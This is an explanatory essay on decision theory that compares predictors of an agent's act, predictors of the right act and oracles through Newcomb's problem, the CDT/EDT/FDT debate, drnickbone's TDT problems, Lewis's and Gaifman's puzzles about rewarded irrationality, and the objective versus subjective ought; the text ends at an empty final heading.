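# Predicting what an agent will do, predicting what it should do, and oracles that announce the right action

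## Choices, predictors and two senses of "should"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Philosophers test its rules against invented cases, many of which involve a being with unusual knowledge of the agent. In the best-known case, the being predicts what the agent will do and sets the rewards accordingly. In others, the being knows what the agent ought to do, or tells the agent which action is right before the agent chooses. These cases look similar, but an argument that works for one often fails for another. Distinguishing them requires some decision theory and care with the word "should".

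### The parts of a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her **acts** are studying and not studying. The **states** are the ways the world may turn out that matter to her, here passing and failing. An act and a state together make an **outcome**, such as studying and passing. A number, called the outcome's **utility**, can represent how much she values it. She also thinks each state more or less probable. The **expected utility** of an act is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

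Suppose passing is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and the effort of studying reduces her utility by 10. She thinks she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.5 chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so she should study.

The encyclopedia's student reasons otherwise. She thinks studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. This is an argument from **dominance**. According to *Newcomb’s problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, one act dominates another if it leaves the agent no worse off under every possible condition and better off under at least one. Not studying beats studying by 10 whether she passes or fails. Her mistake is forgetting that studying helps determine whether she passes.

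The Notre Dame slides therefore restrict the dominance rule to choices in which the states are causally independent of the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise requires the states in an adequate decision matrix to be independent of the acts. But "independent" might mean that the act does not cause the state, or that the act is no evidence about the state. The difference doesn't matter in the student's case, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about the state but does not cause it.

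### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, list Nozick's later discussions of it from 1974 and 1993.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice, and she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing. She has since left. The agent knows all of this, including that the predictor is very reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give her a record of 99% correct forecasts.

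| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. The predictor fixed the contents of the opaque box beforehand, so the agent's choice does not cause them, but it is excellent evidence about them.

**Causal decision theory** (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Since nothing she does now can fill or empty it, a causal decision theorist uses the same *p* for both acts:

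- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* is. The predictor's reliability doesn't affect the comparison, and Howard Sobel, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the case for two-boxing would hold even if the prediction were certain to be accurate. The phrase "best expected effects" is an imperfect slogan for causal decision theory. Brian Hedden has pointed out that the theory's guiding idea is to promote options that *would* have good outcomes if the agent took them. The distinction makes no difference for the boxes, but it explains why causal decision theorists spend so much effort on sentences containing "would".

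**Evidential decision theory** (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. An evidential decision theorist therefore weights each outcome by its probability *given* the act. With a 99% reliable predictor:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

One-boxing has by far the higher expected value. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first sum as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, but give it as $990,000 a little later.) The method works only if the agent assigns both acts a nonzero probability. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, the probability that the box is full given that she takes only one is not well defined.

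Suppose the predictor's forecast is correct with probability *r* for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *r*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × *r* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *r*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r*. Both are worth $500,500 when *r* = 0.5005, and EDT favours one-boxing for any higher *r*. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss because the $1,000,000 prize is a thousand times the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up.

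*The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, an online essay, gives the same threshold and claims that anyone who follows the dominance argument is betting that the predictor is wrong. This is unfair to two-boxers, who may fully expect the predictor to be right and the opaque box to be empty. They take both boxes because, if the opaque box is empty, $1,000 is better than nothing.

Her stronger opponents make a different argument. A spectator betting on the players' winnings would be right to bet that the next one-boxer will leave richer than the next two-boxer. The player has the same evidence as the spectator, so these opponents conclude that she should act on it. Two-boxers answer with cases such as one in the University of Notre Dame slides. A man fears that he has a disease whose sufferers almost always lose weight. Gaining weight would be good news, so he starts to eat as much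 as he can. This is foolish, because weight loss is a symptom of the disease and overeating does nothing to prevent it. Two-boxers think that leaving the $1,000 is foolish in the same way. They grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the game happens to reward irrationality.

Medical examples like these also weaken the objection that nobody will ever meet such a predictor, because the problem only requires an inferior act to be correlated with a good state that it does nothing to cause. Professional philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

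Yudkowsky and Soares propose **functional decision theory** (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. A good forecast of the agent's choice varies with that output, so an FDT agent compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one.

### Will, would and should

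CDT, EDT and FDT are all theories of what an agent *should* do. Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes according to what she thinks the agent *will* do, whatever she thinks it should do. What the agent *would* do under some condition is a third question. It can be true at once that the student will spend the evening watching television, that she would study if her flatmate switched it off, and that she should study in any case.

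"Would" is the trickiest of these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an analysis by Robert Stalnaker on which the claim about the flatmate is true if the student studies in the nearest possible situation where the flatmate switches the television off. On this analysis, the claim can be true even if the flatmate never does so. It also doesn't recommend studying, since a different student might be someone who would go to the pub.

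"Should" (or "ought", which means the same here) is ambiguous. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses a case from Michael Zimmerman that goes back to Donald Regan and Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. On Jill's evidence, drugs A and C each have an even chance of curing him completely and an even chance of killing him. Giving him nothing will leave him permanently ill. Jill cannot know it, but drug A would in fact cure him and drug C would kill him.

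Zimmerman assigns a value of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, 0 to permanent illness and −100 to death. Drugs A and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, while drug B has an expected value of 40. Which drug should Jill prescribe?

The **objective ought** concerns what it would be best to do given all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. In this sense, Jill should prescribe A. The **subjective ought** concerns what it is right or rational to do given the agent's own evidence, and in this sense she should prescribe B. Jill knows when she prescribes B that it is objectively the wrong drug, because one of the other two is a perfect cure. But she can't tell which one, and a wrong guess would kill the patient.

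People switch between the two standards without noticing. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, imagines Jill later learning which drug was the cure. Jill says that prescribing it would have been the right thing, while her patient says that she did the right thing in giving him the safe one, and both are using the word "right" properly.

Philosophers dispute whether one of these is the *real* moral ought. Zimmerman thinks one is. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and that a conscientious Jill would deliberately prescribe B. He concludes that B is not wrong and that the objective view is mistaken. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insists that the right act is the one that is actually best. We can use both notions without taking a side, provided we say which we mean. The subjective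 ought as defined above is based on evidence. Smith and Mason call that standard "prospective" and reserve "subjective" for the standard based on what the agent believes, however unreasonably.

### Three devices

With these distinctions in hand it is possible to say how the beings in the thought experiments differ.

Newcomb's predictor is a **predictor of the act**. She forecasts what the agent will actually do, and she does not reveal her forecast. She does not care why the agent does it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, calls the predictor Omega, who "just cares where we go, not how we got there". Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whether they reasoned their way to that choice or just dislike transparent boxes.

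A **predictor of the right act** forecasts what the agent *ought* to do, whether or not the agent does it. Suppose this predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent ought to one-box. A habitual one-boxer and a habitual two-boxer with the same evidence, facing the same boxes, will find the same contents, because their habits don't affect what they ought to do. The description of this predictor is incomplete unless it specifies which sense of "ought" is meant and, where decision theorists disagree, which theory is correct.

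An **oracle** tells the agent something before she chooses, and the author of the story stipulates that it is always or almost always right. It may tell her what she should do, but it need not give rewards.

A prediction of what an agent will do depends on how the agent acts, while a prediction of what it should do depends on a standard of right action. An oracle that announces the right action also changes what the agent knows.

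We can extend Jill's case to show this. A being who predicts what Jill will do, and knows she is a sensible doctor, will predict drug B. A being who predicts the objectively right act will predict drug A. If the second being doesn't tell her its prediction, drug A still has an expected value of −25 on her evidence, and she subjectively ought to prescribe B. If an oracle instead tells her that drug A is objectively best, and she fully believes it, she can infer that A cures, since it either cures or kills. This new evidence raises A's expected value from −25 to 50, above B's 40, so she now subjectively ought to prescribe A, even though the drugs are unchanged.

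An announcement can also be much less informative than that. Smith describes another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments, and he knows the possible outcomes of each option but none of their probabilities. A senior colleague reliably informs him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't give him the figures behind this verdict. The worst outcome of doing nothing has a value of −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the treatments, and Smith finds it perfectly credible that a conscientious Harry ought to do nothing anyway.

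Mason questions whether the colleague has told Harry anything about Harry's own position. If what is best for an agent depends on the agent's actual beliefs, then the colleague, who knows the probabilities, has told Harry what is best for someone with the colleague's beliefs, and Harry still doesn't know the probabilities. The same doubt applies to any oracle that announces "you ought to do this" in the subjective sense, because the verdict might be based on the oracle's evidence, the agent's evidence before the announcement, or the agent's evidence after hearing it.

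## A predictor of your act and a predictor of the right act

Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the agent and the problem, so we can write the forecast as *A*(agent, problem). A predictor of the right act bases its forecast on the problem and a standard of rationality, such as CDT or EDT, so we can write that forecast as *R*(problem, standard). The problem includes the options, the payoffs, what the agent wants and, where the "ought" is subjective, her evidence. It doesn't include her habits, willpower or the theory she happens to follow.

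If we replace the agent with another who has the same evidence and desires, what the agent will do (*A*) may change, but what it should do (*R*) will not. Changing the standard for right action may change *R* but usually won't change *A*, since someone who has never heard of decision theory will do the same thing whichever theory is correct.

The two forecasts agree on every problem only if the agent is certain to comply with the standard. A less reliable agent may still comply in a particular case, perhaps by accident, like the man who takes one box because he dislikes transparent ones. The forecasts can differ when an agent is weak-willed, believes the wrong theory or miscalculates. They can differ even for a perfectly rational agent if the standard permits more than one act. A shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup may take either, so *R* can only list both, while *A* specifies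 the one she will take.

### Accuracy and correlation

If most people do what they ought to do, a predictor of the right act will also have a good record of predicting what people actually do, although a good record can have very little value.

Suppose 80% of the people who play Newcomb's game take one box, and the predictor forecasts "one box" for everybody. She is right 80% of the time, but her forecast carries no information about any individual, because she would have made the same one for anyone. Every player finds the opaque box full, and the 20% who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000. If a player knows how this predictor works, CDT, EDT and FDT all advise taking both boxes.

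Suppose instead that the predictor correctly predicts 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. Her overall accuracy is the same, but under EDT, taking one box is now worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and taking both is worth 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000.

The difference lies in two rates. Let *a* be the proportion of one-boxers whom the predictor expects to take one box, and *b* the proportion of two-boxers whom she wrongly expects to take one. For EDT, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *a* and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *b* + $1,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001. For the second predictor, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, so the gap is 0.6. The predictor who always forecasts "one box" has *a* = *b* = 1, so the gap is 0.

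A 99% record, such as Yudkowsky and Soares give their predictor, therefore doesn't show whether it predicts your act or the right act unless we know who the players were. Anyone could achieve that record by forecasting "one box" for every player in a population where 99% take one box. Yudkowsky (2010) is more careful in *Timeless Decision Theory*, where the agent has watched a thousand games in which some players took one box and others took both, and the predictor was right every time.

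Correlation is enough for EDT, but under FDT the forecast must depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so that a different output would have meant a different forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. But if both are working out the same sum, their matching answers are no coincidence.

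Across different problems, the forecasts of a predictor of the right act correlate with what sensible people do, because both vary with the problem. Within a single problem, everyone with the same evidence and desires gets the same forecast, so the correlation disappears.

### A million for what the agent ought to do

We can now change the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The boxes are as before, but the opaque one contains $1,000,000 if and only if the agent subjectively ought to take only that box. The agent knows this rule.

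CDT takes both boxes, for the same reason as in the original. If CDT is also the correct standard, the opaque box is empty.

EDT takes both boxes too if the agent is certain what rationality requires. If she is certain that it requires one-boxing, she is certain that the opaque box is full, and she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If she is certain that it requires two-boxing, she compares nothing with $1,000. Her choice tells her nothing about the contents that she didn't already know. (If EDT is the correct standard, she cannot be right in the first case, because EDT is telling her to take both.)

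But she may be unsure what rationality requires, and regard her own choice as good evidence about it. Suppose she thinks that, whichever option she ends up choosing, there is a 90% chance that it is the rational one. Then EDT gives:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

EDT now recommends one box by a wide margin. But if she believes that EDT is the correct standard and works through the sum above, she learns that rationality requires her to take one box. The opaque box must then be full whatever she does, so EDT recommends taking both. The 90% figure makes sense only for an agent who doubts which theory is correct, or who cannot finish the calculation. A predictor who goes by her evidence before the calculation will fill the box, but one who goes by her evidence afterwards will leave it empty.

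If the standard is FDT, the predictor's verdict is whatever FDT outputs for this problem. An FDT agent therefore treats the verdict as varying with her choice, though it is hard to say what it means to suppose that FDT had a different output. If FDT outputs "one box", the opaque box is full and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it outputs "both", the opaque box is empty and she gets $1,000. So she takes one box. Being certain of the verdict doesn't make her choice unstable, as it does for the EDT agent, because she never compares her options with the verdict held fixed.

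An agent who ignores FDT's advice and takes both boxes does even better, collecting $1,001,000, because the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent *ought* to take it alone. The predictor in Newcomb's problem would probably have foreseen that the agent would take both, and left the opaque box empty.

| Standard used by the predictor | What it requires | Agent who complies | Agent who does not |
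|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| EDT, if the agent is certain what it requires | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| FDT | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor may use a different theory from the agent's to determine the right act. An FDT agent who learns that the predictor applies CDT will take both boxes, because what CDT recommends does not depend on what FDT outputs.

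To bring out the difference between the two predictors, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast. The agent accepts, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. In their second case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The same agent refuses a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not prevent the cancer.

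A commitment to take one box is equally useless against a predictor of the right act. It makes the agent more likely to one-box without making one-boxing any more rational. (A commitment that made it impossible to take both boxes might change what she ought to do, but only by giving her a different problem.)

### Simulating someone who follows a theory

In 2012 drnickbone, a pseudonymous user of the discussion site LessWrong, described two problems of nearly this kind in the post *Problematic Problems for TDT*. TDT is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in his 2010 paper and which was the forerunner of FDT. An agent following either theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

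Anyone can make TDT lose by having Omega detect TDT agents and leave their boxes empty. drnickbone sets this aside as plainly unfair and looks for problems where the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

In the first, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. If the simulated agent took one box, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it took both, Omega left the opaque box empty. The other box holds $1,000 as usual.

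A real TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent will decide as it does. It expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box and that the million is therefore there, so it can take both as well. drnickbone points out that the smaller prize could be almost $1,000,000, in which case CDT and EDT agents would win nearly twice as much as TDT agents.

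Omega's forecast here has the form *R*(problem, TDT). If TDT is the correct theory, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent ought to one-box, so this is the changed Newcomb problem again. If TDT is not correct, Omega is predicting what is required by a theory with no special authority.

The second problem has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box it is least likely to choose. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 1/10, so a TDT agent does best by choosing among them with equal probability, which gives it an expected $100,000. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes in box 1. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, open box 1 and take the $1,000,000. With more boxes, a TDT agent's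 chance of getting the money falls further, but other agents can still get it every time.

Several commenters on the post replied that the first problem is covertly discriminatory. One imagined a theory identical to TDT except for some irrelevant difference that lets its follower know it is not the agent Omega simulated. That follower would take both boxes and win $1,001,000. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one TDT program and differ only in a code comment giving their names. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Alice must take one box, but Bob can take both.

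This escape could undermine cooperation between TDT agents. They are supposed to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If a stray comment is enough to separate Bob's decision from Alice's, he may no longer treat her as a partner. One defender of the idea answered that in a prisoner's dilemma each agent faces a near-copy of itself, so their positions are symmetrical, whereas in Omega's problem Alice's choice affects Bob's winnings and his doesn't affect hers. That seems right, but Omega could keep the simulated agent's code secret, and Bob then couldn't know that he wasn't the one simulated.

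Other readers thought that TDT agents faced a different problem from everyone else, because only they have to wonder whether they are inside the simulation. The simulation is odd in any case. If Omega always tells the truth, it must have told the simulated agent that it had already run a simulation, and so on without end. If Omega lies to simulated agents, a TDT agent can't be sure that Omega isn't lying to it. Omega could avoid this by announcing that either it has run such a simulation or the listener is in one.

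The complaint about discrimination is harder to make against a variant in which Omega tosses a coin, and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. Heads leaves the opaque box empty, and tails fills it. A TDT agent takes one box and expects $500,000, while a CDT agent takes both and expects $501,000. (The reader who presented this variant gives the second figure as $500,500, but the smaller box always holds the full $1,000.)

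TDT agents do as well as they can here, because if they also took both boxes, everyone would get $1,000. If CDT agents took one box, everyone would get $1,000,000. Their two-boxing costs them $499,000 each and costs TDT agents $500,000 each, so CDT agents come out ahead only because they lose $1,000 less.

The first problem disadvantages only theories that take one box. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and every player who takes both gets the same $1,000. The second problem disadvantages any theory that replaces TDT in the setup. Followers of that theory have at most a 10% chance of the prize, while an outsider who can predict them can win every time.

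An objector suggested requiring Omega to estimate the simulated agent's probabilities by running it repeatedly. Chance would then decide which box the simulated agent chose least often, and outsiders could no longer tell where the money was. But Omega could inspect the agent's code, or treat the boxes as tied whenever a billion runs showed no significant difference between them.

### Is "fairness" a neutral test?

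Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, claim that it appears superior to CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to a forecast of the choice. They accept that a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, but hold that such a game is no evidence of which theory is better for making decisions.

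It is reasonable to exclude games that reward people for following a particular decision rule. Suppose a predictor pays only people who follow the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule would do very well in that game, but nobody should adopt it for that reason. It is difficult, though, to define "depends only on her behaviour" without deciding the argument in advance.

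drnickbone's first problem shows why. What would a TDT agent have received if it had taken both boxes? Omega has in fact filled the opaque box. If we leave it full, the answer is $1,001,000, the same as for anyone else, and the problem is fair. If we suppose that the simulated agent would have chosen differently too, the answer is $1,000. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 for the same act, so the problem is unfair. The first calculation is how a causal decision theorist reasons, and the second is how TDT and FDT reason.

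The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that a causal decision theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" instead means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. Schwarz grants that on some reading FDT agents achieve more in the long run across many "fair" problems, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

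A more neutral rule is that players who do the same thing must receive the same payment, whoever they are. If the predictor is infallible, Newcomb's problem passes this test, since all actual one-boxers get $1,000,000 and all actual two-boxers get $1,000. Both of drnickbone's problems also pass, but the game in which Omega detects TDT agents does not. The rule doesn't refer to any theory and has an obvious rationale. However, no theory, including FDT, can win every problem that satisfies it. Given any theory, we can work out what its followers do in some game and pay a larger prize to everyone who does something else.

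Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They admit they don't know how to construct such a counterpart for every problem.

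The comparison can help FDT a good deal when a counterpart is available. In the changed Newcomb problem, an FDT agent judged by FDT gets $1,000,000, and a CDT agent judged by CDT gets $1,000. The comparison doesn't help FDT in the ten-box problem, because no theory's followers can have more than a 10% chance in their own version. But Carl and Fiona now face different problems, so Fiona's success in hers does not show that she chose well when both faced the same boxes.

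Another proposal is to exclude payoffs that depend on somebody else's decision. Newcomb's predictor forecasts the player's own choice, whereas Omega simulates a third party and pays the player accordingly. This rule separates *A* from *R*, and it isn't just a way to protect FDT. But it excludes too much, because many ordinary decisions depend on what other people will do. One reader of drnickbone's post imagines a trading program with thousands of near-identical copies already trading in the same market. If the program can make money by doing what the copies don't do, it is in much the same position as the TDT agent with its ten boxes.

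The neutral rule is therefore principled but does not give FDT's defenders the victory they want, and the stronger restrictions either rely on FDT's own idea of dependence or exclude problems that people actually face. Another reader thought it more useful to ask which problems an agent is likely to meet, and here FDT has a better case. A shopkeeper who gives credit to customers with honest faces is a fallible predictor of the act, and most people have dealt with someone like him. Predictors of the right act are harder to find, since a shopkeeper who gave credit to everyone who *ought* to repay would lose too much money to stay in business.

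## Rewards for choosing irrationally

Two-boxers say they end up poorer because Newcomb's game rewards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, drew the general moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. It seems that everyone could accept this, whichever theory of rationality is correct, since a good enough predictor could surely pay people for violating any standard.

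The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), asked whether she could. He was a two-boxer himself and would have liked the answer to be yes, but he concluded that an evidential decision theorist can consistently reject the moral. (He also preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it to be there.)

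### A predictor who changes sides

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the million if and only if she foresees the player taking one box, which is irrational under CDT. Lewis imagines that she announces a new policy of leaving the million if and only if she foresees the choice that is irrational under *EDT*, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational under EDT, she will never leave it. She is as accurate as before, and the player is certain, or nearly certain, that she has predicted correctly.

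To carry out this policy, she must predict what the player will do and know what EDT requires of him. But what EDT requires depends on what he believes about the boxes after hearing her announcement. We can try each possible verdict in turn.

- **EDT calls one-boxing irrational.** The predictor then leaves the million for those she expects to take one box. One box is worth about $1,000,000 and both are worth about $1,000, so EDT calls two-boxing irrational instead.
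- **EDT calls two-boxing irrational.** The million is then there for two-boxers. Both boxes are worth about $1,001,000 and one box is worth almost nothing, so EDT calls one-boxing irrational instead.
- **EDT calls neither irrational.** This requires an exact tie. But the predictor now never leaves the million, so one box is worth nothing and both are worth $1,000. There is no tie, and one-boxing is irrational.

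The two choices can't both be irrational under EDT, because one must have an expected value at least as high as the other's. Lewis concludes that the story contradicts itself. If the predictor convinces the player that she will pay for a certain choice, that choice becomes the one EDT recommends, so she can't convince the player that she will pay for a choice that EDT forbids.

CDT does not have this problem. An announcement can change the probability of the million, but CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever that probability is. One-boxing is therefore always the irrational choice according to CDT, and a predictor who rewards it has set up Newcomb's problem.

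Lewis concludes that the two sides are at a standoff. By the standards of EDT, a player can't knowingly face a game that pays richly for the irrational choice and not for the rational one. Such a reward could come only as a surprise, and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem knew what to expect. One-boxers can therefore go on believing that their expected riches show they chose well, while two-boxers can go on denying it because, by their standards, the game does reward irrationality.

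Some of Lewis's listeners thought the new problem was possible after all. They imagined a player who reasons that he will do whatever EDT recommends, so the million is almost certainly missing, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the $1,000. If he is certain that he won't take just one box, the probability of the million given that he does is undefined, and the contradiction doesn't arise. Lewis answers that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what he will do. The player must be unsure of his beliefs, his desires or the standard he will follow, and Lewis thinks the last is the most plausible. If so, the player can't assume at the outset that he will do what EDT recommends.

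Lewis's argument assumes that the player can work out which choice EDT calls irrational. Suppose he can't, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there whichever choice he makes. EDT then values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, so one-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard and the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. The case is consistent, but a player who took one box would be surprised to get rich, so it falls under Lewis's exception.

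### Does being poor count against two-boxers?

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that "this problem rewards irrationality" may explain why a flawed theory does well in an isolated case. They think EDT's success in Newcomb's problem could be such a case, because EDT gives bad advice in the smoking lesion problem. They say the complaint is circular when made against a new theory such as FDT. They are right that two-boxers need another argument for their standard, but the dominance argument is one.

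The logician Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, is less sympathetic to Lewis. He says that nature may discriminate against clever people and they can do nothing about it, but a two-boxer can do something about his poverty by taking one box. Gaifman compares Lewis to a gambler who sees a coin land tails in 90 of 100 tosses, keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical, and blames nature for his losses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler would have won more if he had bet on tails in those same tosses, whereas the two-boxer would have won $1,000 less if he had taken only one box and the contents had been the same.

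Even one-boxers have to restrict the connection between riches and rationality. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* includes a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who recall a game in which both boxes were transparent. One player, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Erica had found her own large box empty, so Fred went home richer than she did, but she agrees that he was foolish to leave the $1,000. She says that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice.

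Chloe wants to judge players only by the wealth their choices add, not by the wealth they find waiting for them, just as we would judge an heir's investments separately from the inheritance. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But one-boxers have an average of $901,000 in front of them and leave $1,000 behind, while two-boxers take everything in front of them. Erica thinks the one-boxer deserves credit for the million as well, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the million is there. Neither persuades the other, as Lewis would have expected.

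Two-boxers can admit that they would like to have a one-boxer's disposition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". A two-boxer who sees a one-boxer's million seems to envy the one-boxer's choice, but she can say that she envies the *disposition*, which led the predictor to fill the box, and that taking only one box cost the one-boxer $1,000.

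### The Irrational Man

Lewis's contradiction affects EDT but not CDT. A puzzle from Gaifman affects both and involves no predictor. He published an early version in 1983 and credits the original idea to G. Schwartz.

A Mr Z. offers Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam may take the left one and get $10, or take both and get $20. Before he chooses, Mr Z. promises him a bonus of $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Mr Z. is serious, trustworthy and a perfect reasoner. For Gaifman, an act is irrational if the agent believes that some other act would bring him more. (He also considers a weaker standard, on which it is enough that the agent doesn't believe his act to be the best available, and the puzzle survives the change.)

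Without the promise, Adam should take both boxes. He might therefore take one box to be irrational and collect $110. But if he expects $110 from one box and $20 from two, taking one is rational, and he loses the bonus. If he switches to taking both, hoping that this is now irrational, that choice becomes rational for the same reason. He loses the bonus again, so he will immediately regret whichever choice he makes.

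The payoffs show that no verdict on his two acts can stand:

| Acts that count as irrational | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one only | $110 | $20 | Taking one |
| Taking both only | $10 | $120 | Taking both |
| Neither | $10 | $20 | Taking both |
| Each of them | $110 | $120 | Taking both |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the better act counts as irrational. In the third row, taking one box is worse and should count as irrational, but doesn't.

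Adam may decide that nobody could satisfy such a condition, and that he should forget the bonus and take both boxes for $20. But the puzzle then returns, because if taking both is rational, taking one is irrational and would earn him the bonus.

Somebody suggested to Gaifman that Adam should toss a coin, but this doesn't solve Adam's problem. The argument was that Adam can't tell which act is better, so it is rational for him to let chance decide and accept that he won't get the bonus. Tossing a coin, however, is a third option. If it is rational, it earns no bonus and is worth $15 on average. Adam could have had $20 by taking both boxes, so tossing the coin isn't rational after all.

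Gaifman compares this to the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then what it states is correct, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it states is again correct, so it is true. Calling the sentence neither true nor false doesn't resolve the paradox, because a sentence that is neither is still not true, and the same reasoning applies again. Philosophers call this the Strengthened Liar, and it corresponds to the return of Adam's bonus.

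Gaifman answers the Strengthened Liar by saying that no conditions would make the sentence true, so we can't argue that those conditions hold. In the same way, he thinks, Mr Z.'s promise gives Adam no condition to use in deciding. Adam can believe that taking one box is worse than taking two without inferring that taking one would earn the bonus. He should take both boxes and be content with $20.

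The Liar sentence never has a truth value, but once Adam has acted, Mr Z. can judge whether the act was irrational. If Adam takes one box on a whim, believing that taking two would be better, he qualifies for the bonus and will probably be surprised to receive it. This is the exception Lewis made for EDT. Gaifman likens Adam's position to one G. E. Moore noticed: anyone except Moore can sensibly assert "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it."

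### Koons's diagnosis

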